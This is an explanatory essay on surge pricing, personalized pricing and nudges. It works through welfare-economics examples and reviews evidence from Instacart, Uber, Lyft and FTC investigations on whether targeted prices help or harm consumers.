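# Whether Targeted Prices and Nudges Serve the People They Steer

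## What does it mean to steer demand, and what does "efficient" leave out?

Companies and public bodies steer demand when they change prices, or how they present a choice, to shift what people buy, when they travel or how much power they use. Railways sold off-peak tickets and shops held sales long before smartphones, but software can now reset a price every few minutes or set one for a single customer. It does this to maximize its objective, the quantity its owners chose, such as profit or completed trips. Economists usually judge such a system by its efficiency. The people it steers are more likely to care whether they end up better off, which efficiency doesn't guarantee.

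The ride-hailing company Uber raises fares in a neighborhood when ride requests exceed the number of available cars. Its help page, *How surge pricing works*, says this can happen during bad weather, rush hour and special events. Riders then pay more or wait for the fare to fall.

An online shop emails a $10 coupon to a customer who looked at a $60 pair of shoes twice last week without buying. Her neighbor, who tends to buy on the first visit, gets no coupon and pays $60. The shop is guessing at each customer's price sensitivity, meaning how much that person's purchases fall when the price rises.

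A household gets a text message at four in the afternoon asking it to use less electricity between six and nine the next evening. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) reports an experiment in Kyoto prefecture, Japan, in which 154 households received requests like this before hot summer afternoons and cold winter evenings. The households earned nothing for complying and paid their usual rate if they ignored the request.

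### Prices and nudges

The usual alternative to the rainy-day fare and the coupon is uniform pricing, where everyone pays the same price for the same product. In studies of ride-hailing, it means a fare that depends only on the trip, so a five-mile ride costs the same in a downpour as on a quiet morning.

The CMA (2025), Britain's competition regulator, defines dynamic pricing as firms adjusting prices "rapidly and frequently in response to changing demand conditions". In the strict sense, prices also respond to changes in supply, and everyone who looks at a given moment sees the same price. Surge pricing is the ride-hailing version, in which fares rise when drivers are scarce nearby. The CMA opened a project on dynamic pricing partly because AI and other digital tools could make it more common and more sophisticated.

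In personalized pricing, a seller uses data about an individual to set that person's price or discount. Critics and many statutes call it surveillance pricing. The coupon counts as personalized pricing even though it lowers the price, because two people looking at the same shoes at the same time pay different amounts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, draws the same line between dynamic and personalized prices in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The statement accepts that ride fares can differ between adjoining neighborhoods because supply and demand differ, but it treats a fare separately if it is higher because the rider's phone has no competitor's app on it.

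A rough check is to imagine a stranger on the same corner requesting the same trip at the same moment from their own account. If the fare would change with the account holder, part of it is personalized. A fare can also combine surge and personalized pricing, since a company can add a personal markup to a surge.

The text message is a nudge, meaning a change in how someone presents a choice that shifts behavior without a ban or a material change in price. Ito and colleagues could compare the nudge with a price because they charged another 384 households more for power in the same hours. On the chosen days, the rate rose from about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 65, 85 or 105 cents. The request alone cut use by 8% at first, but the effect faded as the messages continued and averaged about 3%. The higher price cut use by 15 to 16%, but the texts announcing it also asked people to use less, so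 that figure measures the combined effect of the price and the request.

Prices and nudges can both burden a household, in different ways. A higher price at seven takes more money from anyone who has to cook then. A nudge leaves the rate unchanged, but a family that responds to it may sit in a colder room. Some nudges may also manipulate people rather than inform them.

### Three riders and one car

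To work out who gains, economists start from willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something. It depends on income as well as need. The buyer's surplus is willingness to pay minus the price, an idea that The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* traces to Jules Dupuit in 1844 and Alfred Marshall in 1890. In an example from Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, someone who would pay $20 for a ride home and pays $15 has a surplus of $5. Consumer surplus is the sum of these surpluses over all buyers. Total welfare adds up the gains of buyers, sellers, workers and the platform, counting each dollar equally.

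Suppose one car is available on the wet evening and three people want it. Ana would pay at most $40, Ben $25 and Chloe $15. To keep the sums simple, assume the trip costs the driver nothing extra. The fare then only moves money from the rider to the driver and the platform, so total welfare is what the ride is worth to whoever gets it.

At a fixed fare of $10, all three ask for the car, and the app picks one at random. The ride is worth ($40 + $25 + $15) ÷ 3, or $26.67, on average. The winner pays $10, so expected rider surplus is $16.67. At a fare of $30, only Ana asks. The ride is then worth $40, and her surplus is $10.

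Total welfare has gone up by $13.33, but the riders as a group have lost $6.67. The driver and the platform collect $20 more, which they divide according to the take rate, the share of the payment that the platform keeps. Ana loses nothing on average, because she has exchanged a one-in-three chance of a $30 surplus for a certain $10. Ben loses $5 in expectation and Chloe $1.67. A smaller fare increase helps the group only within a narrow range. At a fare just above $15, Chloe drops out, and a lottery between Ana and Ben leaves the riders with about $17.50 on average, slightly more than the $16.67 they had at $10. Above about $15.83, the riders are worse off than they were at $10. The fare has to exceed $25 for Ben to drop out and Ana to be sure of getting the car, which leaves her with a surplus of less than $15.

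Something close to the lottery happened in New York early on New Year's Day 2015, when a fault switched off Uber's surge algorithm across the city for 26 minutes. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, reports that fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. A few riders got a bargain, but most people who requested a car did not get one. Two of the three authors worked for Uber, and the paper judges the episode by total surplus, a measure on which the lottery is bound to score badly.

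The example so far holds the number of cars at one, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a second driver stays at home when the fare is $10 but comes out when it is $20. Ana and Ben now both ride, while Chloe still walks. Ana keeps $20 and Ben $5, so rider surplus is $25, well above what it was at the low fixed fare. Any fare below about $24.17 leaves the riders better off as a group, provided it brings out the second car. Total welfare rises too, even after subtracting the second driver's cost of coming out.

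| Cars and fares | Who rides | Value of the rides | Rider surplus | Drivers and platform receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car, $10 | One of the three, at random | $26.67 on average | $16.67 on average | $10 |
| One car, $30 | Ana | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| Two cars, $20 each | Ana and Ben | $65 | $25 | $40 |
| Three cars, a personal price for each rider | All three | $80 | $0 | $80 |

Higher fares may bring out more cars. In *An empirical analysis of taxi, Lyft and Uber rides*, Brodeur and Nield (2018) found that Uber rides in New York rose by about 22% in rainy hours and Lyft rides by 19%, while taxi rides, whose fares did not surge, rose by only 5%. They interpret the gap as a sign that surge pricing draws in drivers. The data fit that explanation, but people sheltering indoors may also prefer using an app to hailing a cab in the rain.

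The last row of the table shows what can happen when a seller knows each customer's limit and has no competition. Three cars are waiting, and the seller charges Ana $40, Ben $25 and Chloe $15. All three ride and total welfare is as high as possible, but the riders keep none of it. The FTC describes the same extreme, in which a monopolist with perfect personalization captures the entire consumer surplus, but adds that real companies estimate willingness to pay imperfectly and usually face competitors. How close a seller can get to that extreme depends on its market power, meaning its ability to hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. If a second company had idle cars on the same corner, competition would soon push Ana's price below $40.

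### The compensation test

Economists would call the move from $10 to $30 efficient, even with one car and with the riders worse off. The reasoning goes back to two 1939 papers by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who both wanted to assess policies without measuring one person's happiness against another's. A change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto) requires no such comparison, but such changes are rare. As Hicks pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), any change in prices benefits one side of a market and damages the other.

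They got round this by counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still have something left. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. The economist only had to show that the gains were large enough to cover the landowners' losses. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law quotes Kaldor as saying that whether the landowners should actually get the money was "a political question".

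The $30 fare passes the test. The driver and the platform are $20 ahead, so they could pay Ben $5 and Chloe $1.67 and still keep $13.33. The test does not require these payments, and nobody makes them.

One logical objection is that the test can approve both a change and its reversal. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this can happen when the change produces more of one good and less of another. It does not happen in the three-rider case, because going back to $10 would gain the riders $6.67 and cost the driver and the platform $20. The problem arises when relative prices shift a great deal, and it is probably slight for a ride that takes a small part of anyone's budget.

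The objection that matters more for steering systems is that the compensation stays hypothetical. The economist David Friedman argues in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that this defeats the test's purpose. If nobody pays the losers, some people have gained and others have lost, and calling the result good requires the comparison between people that the test was meant to avoid. That seems right. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, takes the more modest view that Kaldor's test works best as a test of economic efficiency, which leaves open, as Kaldor did, the question of who should have the money.

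Hicks did not think that passing the test settled the matter either. He wrote that whether to compensate in a particular case is "a question of distribution", on which no generally acceptable principle exists. He noted that past reforms had mostly gone ahead without compensation and had "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a scheme for compensating the losers, and to withhold approval until they had judged the effects of both. A city that raised road charges could follow this advice by cutting another tax, but a ride-hailing company has no obvious reason to send Chloe $1.67 in compensation.

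The total also counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. Ana may be on the way to a second party, and Chloe may be a night nurse with $15 to last until payday, but the total would be the same whatever their incomes. When Hall and colleagues write that surge pricing gives rides to those who "value them most", this is true of value in dollars and may or may not be true of need. Hicks criticized Marshall and another economist, Arthur Pigou, for adding up gains while ignoring that money means more to the poor. He observed that equal weights are "just one possible system of weights", and weighting dollars by need is another.

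A system can raise total welfare without benefiting the people it steers. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used a model built from Uber's data to compare surge pricing with a simulated alternative in which Uber set the overall price level but fares did not surge. Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders gained 3.57%, while drivers, whom the fares also steer, lost 0.98% and the platform's current profits fell by 0.50%. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) estimated that personalized prices on Liftago, a Prague platform where taxi drivers bid for trips, would raise overall surplus by 5.2% and lower consumer surplus by 2.5%, with the drivers and the platform gaining. The two sets of percentages have different bases, so their sizes can't be compared, but total welfare rose in both studies, while riders gained in one and lost in the other.

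## How do companies set a price for one person, and how common is it?

The seller in the example of three riders and three cars knew the highest price each rider would pay. Real companies never see that price. They see who bought at the price offered and who didn't, and they use many such cases to estimate how likely a given customer is to buy at other prices.

### From random prices to a personal price

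Old sales records are a poor basis for the estimate, because shops tend to raise prices when demand is already strong. A stall that charges more for umbrellas on wet days will sell most of them at its highest price, and a careless analyst would conclude that raising the price increases sales. Companies can avoid this problem by setting prices at random for a while. Chance then decides which customers see $10 and which see $12, so a difference in how often the two groups buy can be attributed to the price.

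Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, a website that sells recruitment services to employers. They first quoted new customers a random monthly price and used the responses to estimate how price sensitivity varied with what the company knew about customers, such as their number of employees. They then used these estimates to set the most profitable price for each customer in a new group, and profits rose. Dubé and Misra predicted that total consumer surplus would fall, although most customers would pay less than under the most profitable uniform price.

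*Robust personalized pricing under uncertainty of purchase probabilities* (2024) divides the usual calculation into two steps. Analysts first build a model that predicts each customer's chance of buying at each price. They often use boosted decision trees, which add up many small rules such as "if the customer has fewer than 20 employees, lower the estimate". A program then picks the candidate price with the highest expected profit, which is the margin (price minus cost) times the chance of a sale.

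Suppose an item costs the shop $4 and the shop is choosing between prices of $10 and $12. Customers A and B are equally likely to buy at $10, but B is much less likely than A to buy at $12.

| Customer | Chance of buying at $10 | Expected profit at $10 | Chance of buying at $12 | Expected profit at $12 | Price offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | $3.00 | 0.45 | $3.60 | $12 |
| B | 0.50 | $3.00 | 0.30 | $2.40 | $10 |

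The shop expects to earn $6.60 from the pair, compared with $6.00 under either uniform price. A now pays more if the shop used to charge everyone $10, and B now pays less if it used to charge everyone $12.

The shop can also choose the wrong price. If A's true chance of buying at $12 is 0.35, the higher price earns $2.80 on average, and the shop should have stayed at $10. Such mistakes are common because the price that looks best is often one at which the model overestimates demand. Dubé and Misra guarded against this by averaging profit over the range of demand estimates that fitted their data, instead of using a single estimate.

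A shop that stops experimenting may never notice its mistake, and its estimates become outdated as customers and competitors change. Bandit methods, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines, let it keep learning while it sells. In *Nonparametric Pricing Analytics with Customer Covariates* (2018), customers arrive one at a time, and the firm sets a price for each based on that customer's data and everything that has happened so far. Most of the time the firm charges what looks best for that sort of customer, but sometimes it tries a price it knows less about. In the example, each trial of $10 on a customer like A costs the shop 60 cents in expected profit, so it wants to run no more trials than it needs.

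A simple bandit treats every sale as separate. Reinforcement learning also accounts for how today's offer affects later behavior. A customer who gets a coupon after every abandoned basket may learn to abandon baskets, so a system trained to maximize a year's profit might hold back a coupon that a bandit would send. It might also sell at a loss to a new customer who seems likely to stay after the price goes up.

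### Coupons and messages

A shop can charge personal prices while showing everyone the same price tag. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) calculates the most profitable price for each customer from an estimate of their price sensitivity, and assumes the retailer delivers it through targeted coupons and emails. If the tag reads $12 and only B gets a $2 coupon, A pays $12 and B pays $10, the same as in the table.

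Companies use uplift modeling to decide who gets a coupon, which estimates how much the coupon would change each person's chance of buying. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the coupon, so analysts hand out coupons at random and compare similar people who did and didn't receive one.

*Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) describes a method that divides a coupon's uplift, the increase in a customer's chance of buying, by its expected cost. The method picks the coupon value with the best return and sends nothing if that return is below a set threshold. Suppose a $2 coupon raises customer A's chance of buying from 0.45 to 0.50. It costs the shop $1 on average, because A uses it half the time, so an extra sale to A costs $20 in coupons. The same coupon raises customer B's chance from 0.30 to 0.50, also for $1 on average, so an extra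 sale to B costs $5. A sale at full price earns the shop $8, so the shop sends the coupon only to B.

Targeted pricing puts loyal customers at a disadvantage. In a study of pricing tools, FTC staff (2025) give the example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to customers who seem to be leaving. *SACO* (2025), a framework for distributing coupons within a budget, counts reaching highly price-sensitive users as a success.

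Who gets an offer also depends on the company's objective. *FunnelCausalNet* (2026), which draws on randomized trials of several coupon sizes, points out that ranking users by extra purchases can give a very different order from ranking them by extra sales revenue. Depending on the objective, a person whom a coupon would prompt to place a $60 order may rank above or below two people whom it would prompt to place $15 orders.

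Companies can use the same method to target nudges. A power company could estimate how much each household cuts its use after a text message, then text only the households that respond most. Messages cost almost nothing to send, so a company has little reason to hold one back unless it puts people off. In one of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, a sports-betting site shows a pop-up about popular events when a visitor moves the cursor to close the tab. The uplift in that case is the increase in the chance that the visitor bets, which doesn't measure whether the visitor is glad the next day to have bet.

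### People who cannot walk away

In the table, raising the price from $10 to $12 raises the margin from $6 to $8, which pays off if a customer's chance of buying at $12 is more than three-quarters of their chance at $10. The proportion is 90% for A, who gets the $12 price, and 60% for B, who gets the $10 price. How often the person buys makes no difference, so someone whose chance falls from 0.10 to 0.09 also gets the $12 price.

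The general rule comes from weighing a small price rise. The seller gains a little on every sale that still goes ahead and loses the whole margin on every sale that doesn't. At the most profitable price *p*, with unit cost *c*, the two balance when

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *ε*

where *ε* is the percentage fall in purchases when the price goes up by 1%. For an item that costs $4, the best price is $6 for a customer with an *ε* of 3, $8 for one with an *ε* of 2 and $12 for one with an *ε* of 1.5.

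Two customers can have the same *ε* for very different reasons. One may be rich and love the brand, while the other has no car, a sick child and only one pharmacy within reach. Both keep buying when the price rises, so both get the high price. The company doesn't have to look for stranded customers, because any data associated with continuing to buy at a higher price (a late hour, a remote address, a request for fast delivery) will improve the prediction and push up the price. In another of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, a retailer sees that a customer has chosen fast delivery for infant formula and infers that the customer is a rushed parent who may be less sensitive to price. Deleting an obvious field such as disability may not help much if it can be inferred from the rest of the data.

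Consumer Reports, an American consumer-testing nonprofit, interviewed Gretchen Forsyth, a legally blind 75-year-old in a Las Vegas suburb, for its investigation *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. She uses Uber and Lyft to reach shops and doctors, and said she felt "trapped" by the lack of other reliable transport. The investigation did not establish that she pays more than her neighbors. But she is the kind of rider who would keep booking if fares rose, so a company that based prices on predicted behavior would have a reason to charge her more.

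Poverty can also lower a customer's price, since people with little money are often quick to stop buying when prices rise. At ZipRecruiter, smaller firms were more likely to get a price below the best uniform price. Customers pay more under this method when they lack alternatives. A rival selling the same item for $10 would protect A, just as a second company's idle cars would protect Ana.

### Who uses the tools

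Nobody has a reliable count of the companies that set personal prices. Dubé and Misra wrote in 2022 that the extent of the practice was unknown. Lawmakers have begun to restrict it anyway. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that New York's city council moved to ban it in November.

The FTC staff study is the closest thing to an official survey. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing tools to hand over information. In January 2025 the staff published early findings from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental firms and online casinos. Some of their tools could record how far a shopper scrolled, which product names the mouse highlighted and how much of a video the shopper watched.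 Several firms told clients to expect revenue growth of 2 to 5% or margin increases of 1 to 4%.

Some of the 250 companies used the tools to set one price for a whole group of shops, and others sold only to businesses, so the figure is not a count of companies charging personal prices. The document's examples, including the pharmacy, the betting site and the rushed parent, illustrate what the tools could do. Some of the firms objected that their products did not set individual prices. The revenue figures come from the sellers' own documents and marketing, and the staff had not yet established how the tools affected prices.

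*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) complained that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out findings from a couple of months of documents to get a press release before the change of president. Ferguson has since become the agency's chair. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, reports in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) that the Trump administration then shelved the investigation.

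Personal promotions are much easier to find than personal base prices. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a system that the Brazilian food-delivery company iFood uses to choose promotions for customers who have stopped ordering. In a live trial, the system produced 1% more conversions than an earlier method while spending 6% less on promotions, and iFood extended it to all its lapsed customers. In American ride-hailing, a team at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21.25% in 2025, while Uber's share rose from 8.5% to 11.67%. Not all of those discounts were personal, but both companies say they use personal data to offer some of them.

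### Instacart's grocery prices

Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union looked for price differences directly. In September 2025 they ran five sessions with 437 volunteers on Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform. In each session, the volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Many submissions were incomplete or contained errors, which left 193 for analysis.

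About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One shop in Washington sold a dozen eggs at five prices from $3.99 to $4.79. The gaps partly canceled out across a basket, so totals differed by about 7%. Groundwork Collaborative estimated from this that a family of four could pay an extra $1,200 a year. That estimate compares a family that gets the most expensive basket every week with one that always gets the cheapest. A family whose prices varied at random would lose far less.

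The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain who paid more. The differences were small and not statistically significant. With only 193 people across five tests, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and they had no shopping history for the volunteers who tested Safeway stores. Shoppers did fall into a few groups whose members saw identical prices on every item, as they would if they had been randomly assigned to test groups. At one Target in Minnesota, seven such groups covered nearly everyone.

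Instacart likewise said that it assigned customers to the tests at random by product category and location, that it used no personal or demographic data, and that most customers saw the standard price. It said that only ten retailers took part, all of which already charged more online than in their shops, and that the short tests helped them learn which prices mattered most to customers. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set those prices. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a markup to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that markup should be.

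So the volunteers had probably encountered the random-price stage of the method. Instacart, which had bought the software's maker, Eversight, in 2022, told retailers on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Its chief executive told investors that the company's pricing software helped identify the product categories in which customers were more sensitive to price. A grocer can use that knowledge to raise the price of crackers for everybody, but to raise it for one shopper, the grocer would have to link the results to data about individuals. Instacart says it did not do this for item prices, though it said food brands advertising on the platform might use behavioral data to choose discounts.

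The test also revealed a practice closer to a nudge. At a Safeway in Washington, every volunteer could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others, so the discount looked bigger to some volunteers than to others.

On December 22, 2025, Instacart announced that it would end all tests of item prices. The company maintained that the tests had never been surveillance pricing, but conceded that they had "missed the mark for some customers". Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts on the platform.

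### Uber and Lyft fares

Consumer Reports then studied ride-hailing. In March and April 2026, 174 of its volunteers in 18 states looked up fares on Uber and Lyft, generally within six minutes of one another and often within the same minute. They saw several prices for each of the 30 routes in the online tests. In June, Consumer Reports published a median gap of about 50% between the lowest and highest price groups and judged nearly 11% of the advertised discounts to be fake. Uber then checked the data against its own records and found errors by three volunteers, such as a wrong address. After Consumer Reports removed those quotes, the median gap fell to 42.4% and the share of discounts judged fake rose to 12.4%.

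The 42.4% figure compares the highest and lowest fares on each route, not the fares of two typical riders, and that gap tends to widen as more people take part. It also includes discounts. When 18 volunteers checked an Uber ride near Phoenix at 5:47 one evening, base fares ranged from roughly $55 to $60, a spread of about 9%. After promotions, the fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a spread of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, base fares differed by 16%, while final fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Much of the variation on these routes came from promotions, which both companies admit they vary from person to person.

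In a letter to the FTC, Consumer Reports (2026) counted a discount as fake if the rider still paid more than the median undiscounted fare for the route. On one Florida route, Uber crossed out $98.95 and offered one volunteer the ride for $89.05, while another volunteer saw $65.95 with no discount. About half of all quotes came with a discount, and roughly 6% of all quotes had a fake one by this definition.

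Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) denies that the company personalizes prices or uses a rider's behavior, customer segment, phone model or battery level to set them. Uber argues that the study's volunteers were getting prices for different trips. It says that its fares can change within seconds, while a screenshot records only the minute, and that the app holds a fare for a while so that it doesn't change as the rider decides. It adds that two phones side by side can report different locations, which changes the route and the driver's journey to the pickup, and that the volunteers' own requests might have looked like a surge in demand. Uber also says that over 80% of the undiscounted fares it could see were within 5% of the median for their route.

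Uber rejects the charge of fake discounts for the same reason. It says $1 off a $12 trip is a real discount even if the median fare on that route is $10. It adds that the banner "Fares lower than usual" compares a fare with past fares and does not advertise a promotion.

In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Lyft's head of rideshare, Patil (2026), writes that the base fare depends on the trip, the time of day, nearby drivers, demand, and tolls and fees. According to Patil, Lyft does not use age, income, race, saved addresses, phone type, spending habits or whether the rider has a competitor's app, and people who make the same request at the same moment see the same base fare. When many people check the same route at once, Lyft's software counts this as a rise in demand and fares change. Promotions, however, vary by account, with offers for new riders, lapsed riders and holders of certain credit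 cards. Patil writes that a fare discounted at 2:00 might still be higher than the undiscounted fare at 2:03.

Consumer Reports doesn't dispute that base fares are set without personal data, but it doubts that market conditions explain all the differences in fares. Its experts thought a few dozen people checking fares in a large city were unlikely to cause a surge, and Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge algorithm, said the data did show a baseline price. On the Florida route, 40 riders saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. That many near-identical fares make it hard to believe that prices were changing every second, but they are also strong evidence against a separate base fare for each rider.

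A smaller test suggests the same thing. For CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?*, eight people in a Los Angeles conference room looked up five rides with their phones side by side. Fares often differed by only a couple of cents, but one person with a 5% Lyft discount got a fare about 50 cents higher than people without one.

Consumer Reports also compared receipts from riders and drivers in Portland, Oregon, and calculated that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber says its American take rate is about 20%, and Lyft says its own is about 14%. Most of the dispute is over insurance, which the companies don't count as part of their share. Uber also objects that the drivers were paid less for reaching the pickup because they were waiting next to the riders.

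Both companies hold patents on more personal methods, and Lyft's include a score for a rider's willingness to pay. A patent shows that a company has thought of a method, but many patented methods are never used.

### A test that could show personalization

A seller that knows nothing about two people can still show them different prices for the same thing because they asked at different times, were in different places, or were randomly assigned to different groups in an experiment. The ride-hailing volunteers also differed in other ways. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the reporter Derek Kravitz says some had location services on and some had them off, and some belonged to Uber's paid membership scheme.

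A better test would compare pairs of accounts that differ in only one way, such as whether the user has tended to accept the first fare or to check it and leave. Researchers would request the same trip from both accounts at the same second and place, then swap the accounts between the phones and repeat. If the same account still gets the higher fare, the phone and its location reading are not the cause. Researchers would also test pairs of matching accounts to measure how much fares differ for reasons unrelated to the user.

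Comparing one pair of accounts is not enough, because a random experiment can also keep an account on a high price for weeks. Researchers need to show that the price difference tracks the trait across many accounts. Suppose that fares for identical requests vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and that a company adds 2% for one kind of customer. Researchers would need about 100 independent quotes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the markup, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A test of that size using new accounts would still miss a markup that depended on years of real purchases.

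An auditor inside the company could settle the matter faster by rerunning the pricing software on a logged request with another customer's data, keeping the time, place and number of drivers the same. Uber's records were detailed enough for it to re-identify the anonymized volunteers and find their mistakes. But Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing models for the city of San Francisco, told Consumer Reports that neither company allows independent audits. Uber calls the information "sensitive intellectual property".

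## When does charging people different prices leave them better off?

A seller with no rivals can always ignore what it knows about its customers and charge everyone the same. Being able to charge different prices therefore never lowers its profit, but it can leave customers much worse off. Economists call this practice price discrimination, a term that implies no prejudice. The simplest version splits customers into two groups, such as students and everyone else. Personalized pricing treats each customer as a separate group.

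### Total sales have to rise

Suppose a website rents a film to two groups of equal size, and each extra rental costs the site nothing. In the first group, the chance that a customer rents at a price of *p* dollars is 1 − *p*/20, so nobody would pay more than $20. In the second group it is 1 − *p*/10, so nobody would pay more than $10. The most profitable uniform price is $6.67. If the site can tell the groups apart, it charges the first group $10 and the second $5.

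| Average per customer | Uniform price ($6.67) | Group prices ($10 and $5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Profit | $3.33 | $3.75 |
| Consumer surplus | $2.50 | $1.875 |
| Total welfare | $5.83 | $5.625 |

The site rents out the film just as often as before, but to different people. One in six of the first group stops renting, and they valued the film at between $6.67 and $10, or $8.33 on average. One in six of the second group starts renting, and they value it at only $5.83 on average. Each swap therefore loses $2.50 of value on average, and with one swap for every twelve customers, total welfare falls by about 21 cents per customer. Buyers lose three times that much, because the site's profit rises.

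Arthur Pigou proved in 1920 that switching from a uniform price to different prices leaves total sales unchanged if each group's demand is a straight line, as it is here, and the uniform price serves every group. Hal Varian proved a more general rule in 1985, building on Schmalensee's *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination* (1981). He showed that price discrimination can raise total welfare only if it raises total sales, which is often called the output test. At a uniform price, everyone who values the product above that price buys it. A sale lost to a price rise was therefore worth at least the old price to the buyer, and a sale gained from a price cut is worth at most the old price. If the seller loses as many sales as it gains, total welfare cannot go up. The test assumes that every customer costs the same to serve. Where costs differ, prices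 that reflect those differences can raise total welfare even if sales fall.

Charging two groups different prices can raise total welfare only if total sales increase, but an increase in sales doesn't guarantee a gain. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009) show in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature* that when each group's price sensitivity *ε* is constant at every price, separate prices raise total sales, yet total welfare falls if the two values of *ε* differ by one or less. With some other shapes of demand, total welfare rises as the two prices begin to move apart, then falls as the gap widens. In those cases, a modest student discount could produce more total welfare than either a uniform price or the pair of prices that earns the seller the most.

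As with Ana's $30 fare, buyers can lose even when total welfare rises. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and five people would pay $10 for it, another five would pay $6, and six would pay $3. The seller can identify only the first five. If it must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $6, where it makes ten sales for $60 and buyers get a surplus of $20. If it can set separate prices, it charges the first five $10 and everyone else $3. All sixteen people then buy, and total welfare rises from $80 to $98, but the seller gets $83 of that and the buyers' surplus falls to $15.

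### People whom one price shuts out

Aguirre and colleagues assume that the uniform price already serves both groups. Price discrimination has its best case when it doesn't.

In a variation on the film site example, the second group is poorer, so nobody in it would pay more than $4 and the chance of a rental at price *p* is 1 − *p*/4. The best single price that serves both groups is about $3.33, which earns the site $1.67 per customer. The site earns more, $2.50 per customer, by charging $10 and renting only to the first group. Once it can set separate prices, the first group still pays $10 and the second pays $2. Average sales per customer double from 0.25 to 0.50, profit rises from $2.50 to $3.00, and consumer surplus rises from $1.25 to $1.50.

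Nobody pays more than before, so this is a Pareto improvement. Student tickets and medicines sold cheaply in poor countries may work this way.

The argument depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged. In this example, the site's most profitable uniform price excludes the second group only if the most that anyone in it would pay is less than $6.67. If that maximum is between $6.67 and $20, the most profitable uniform price serves both groups, and separate prices lower total welfare, as in the first example. With separate prices, the poorer group gets the lower price in both cases, so that discount doesn't show that a uniform price would have excluded them.

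### The same buyers, grouped differently

So far the groups have been fixed, but they depend on which customer data a seller can use. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision can matter as much as demand.

Suppose 18 people want a song that costs nothing to copy. Six would pay up to $1, six up to $2 and six up to $3. If everyone is charged the same price, the most profitable price is $2, at which twelve people buy and the seller makes $24. A price of $1 or $3 would bring in only $18. At $2, the six people willing to pay $3 each save $1, so consumer surplus is $6. Averaged over all 18 people, profit is $4/3 and consumer surplus is $1/3.

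Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The limits of price discrimination*, worked out how extra data could divide the gains in such a market. Buyers as a group can't lose, since nobody has to buy. The seller can't make less than $24, since it could ignore the data and charge everyone $2. Together they can't gain more than $36, the song's total value to all 18 people. The paper proved that any division of the gains within these limits can result from some way of grouping the buyers, with the seller charging each group the most profitable price. The buyers' surplus can therefore be anything from $0 to $12, or from zero to two-thirds of a dollar per person. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to a secondary claim in the paper, but they don't affect this main result.

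| How the seller sees the 18 buyers | Prices | Copies sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | $2 | 12 | $24 | $6 |
| Sorted by willingness to pay | $1, $2 and $3 | 18 | $36 | $0 |
| Two mixed groups | $1 for twelve people, $2 for six | 18 | $24 | $12 |

The first mixed group contains all six of the $1 buyers, two of the $2 buyers and four of the $3 buyers. The seller makes $12 from this group whether it charges $1, $2 or $3, so it loses nothing by charging $1. The second group contains the other four $2 buyers and the other two $3 buyers, and the seller makes the most from them by charging $2. At these prices everyone buys, and the seller makes $24 in total, the same as with no data.

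In that arrangement, the seller earns the same from the first group at $1 as at $3, and if it charged $3, buyers would keep only $2 in total. Moving one $3 buyer into the second group removes this risk, because the seller then earns $11 from the first group at a price of $1, compared with $10 at $2 and $9 at $3. Buyers keep $11 in total and the seller makes $25, so both do better than under the uniform price.

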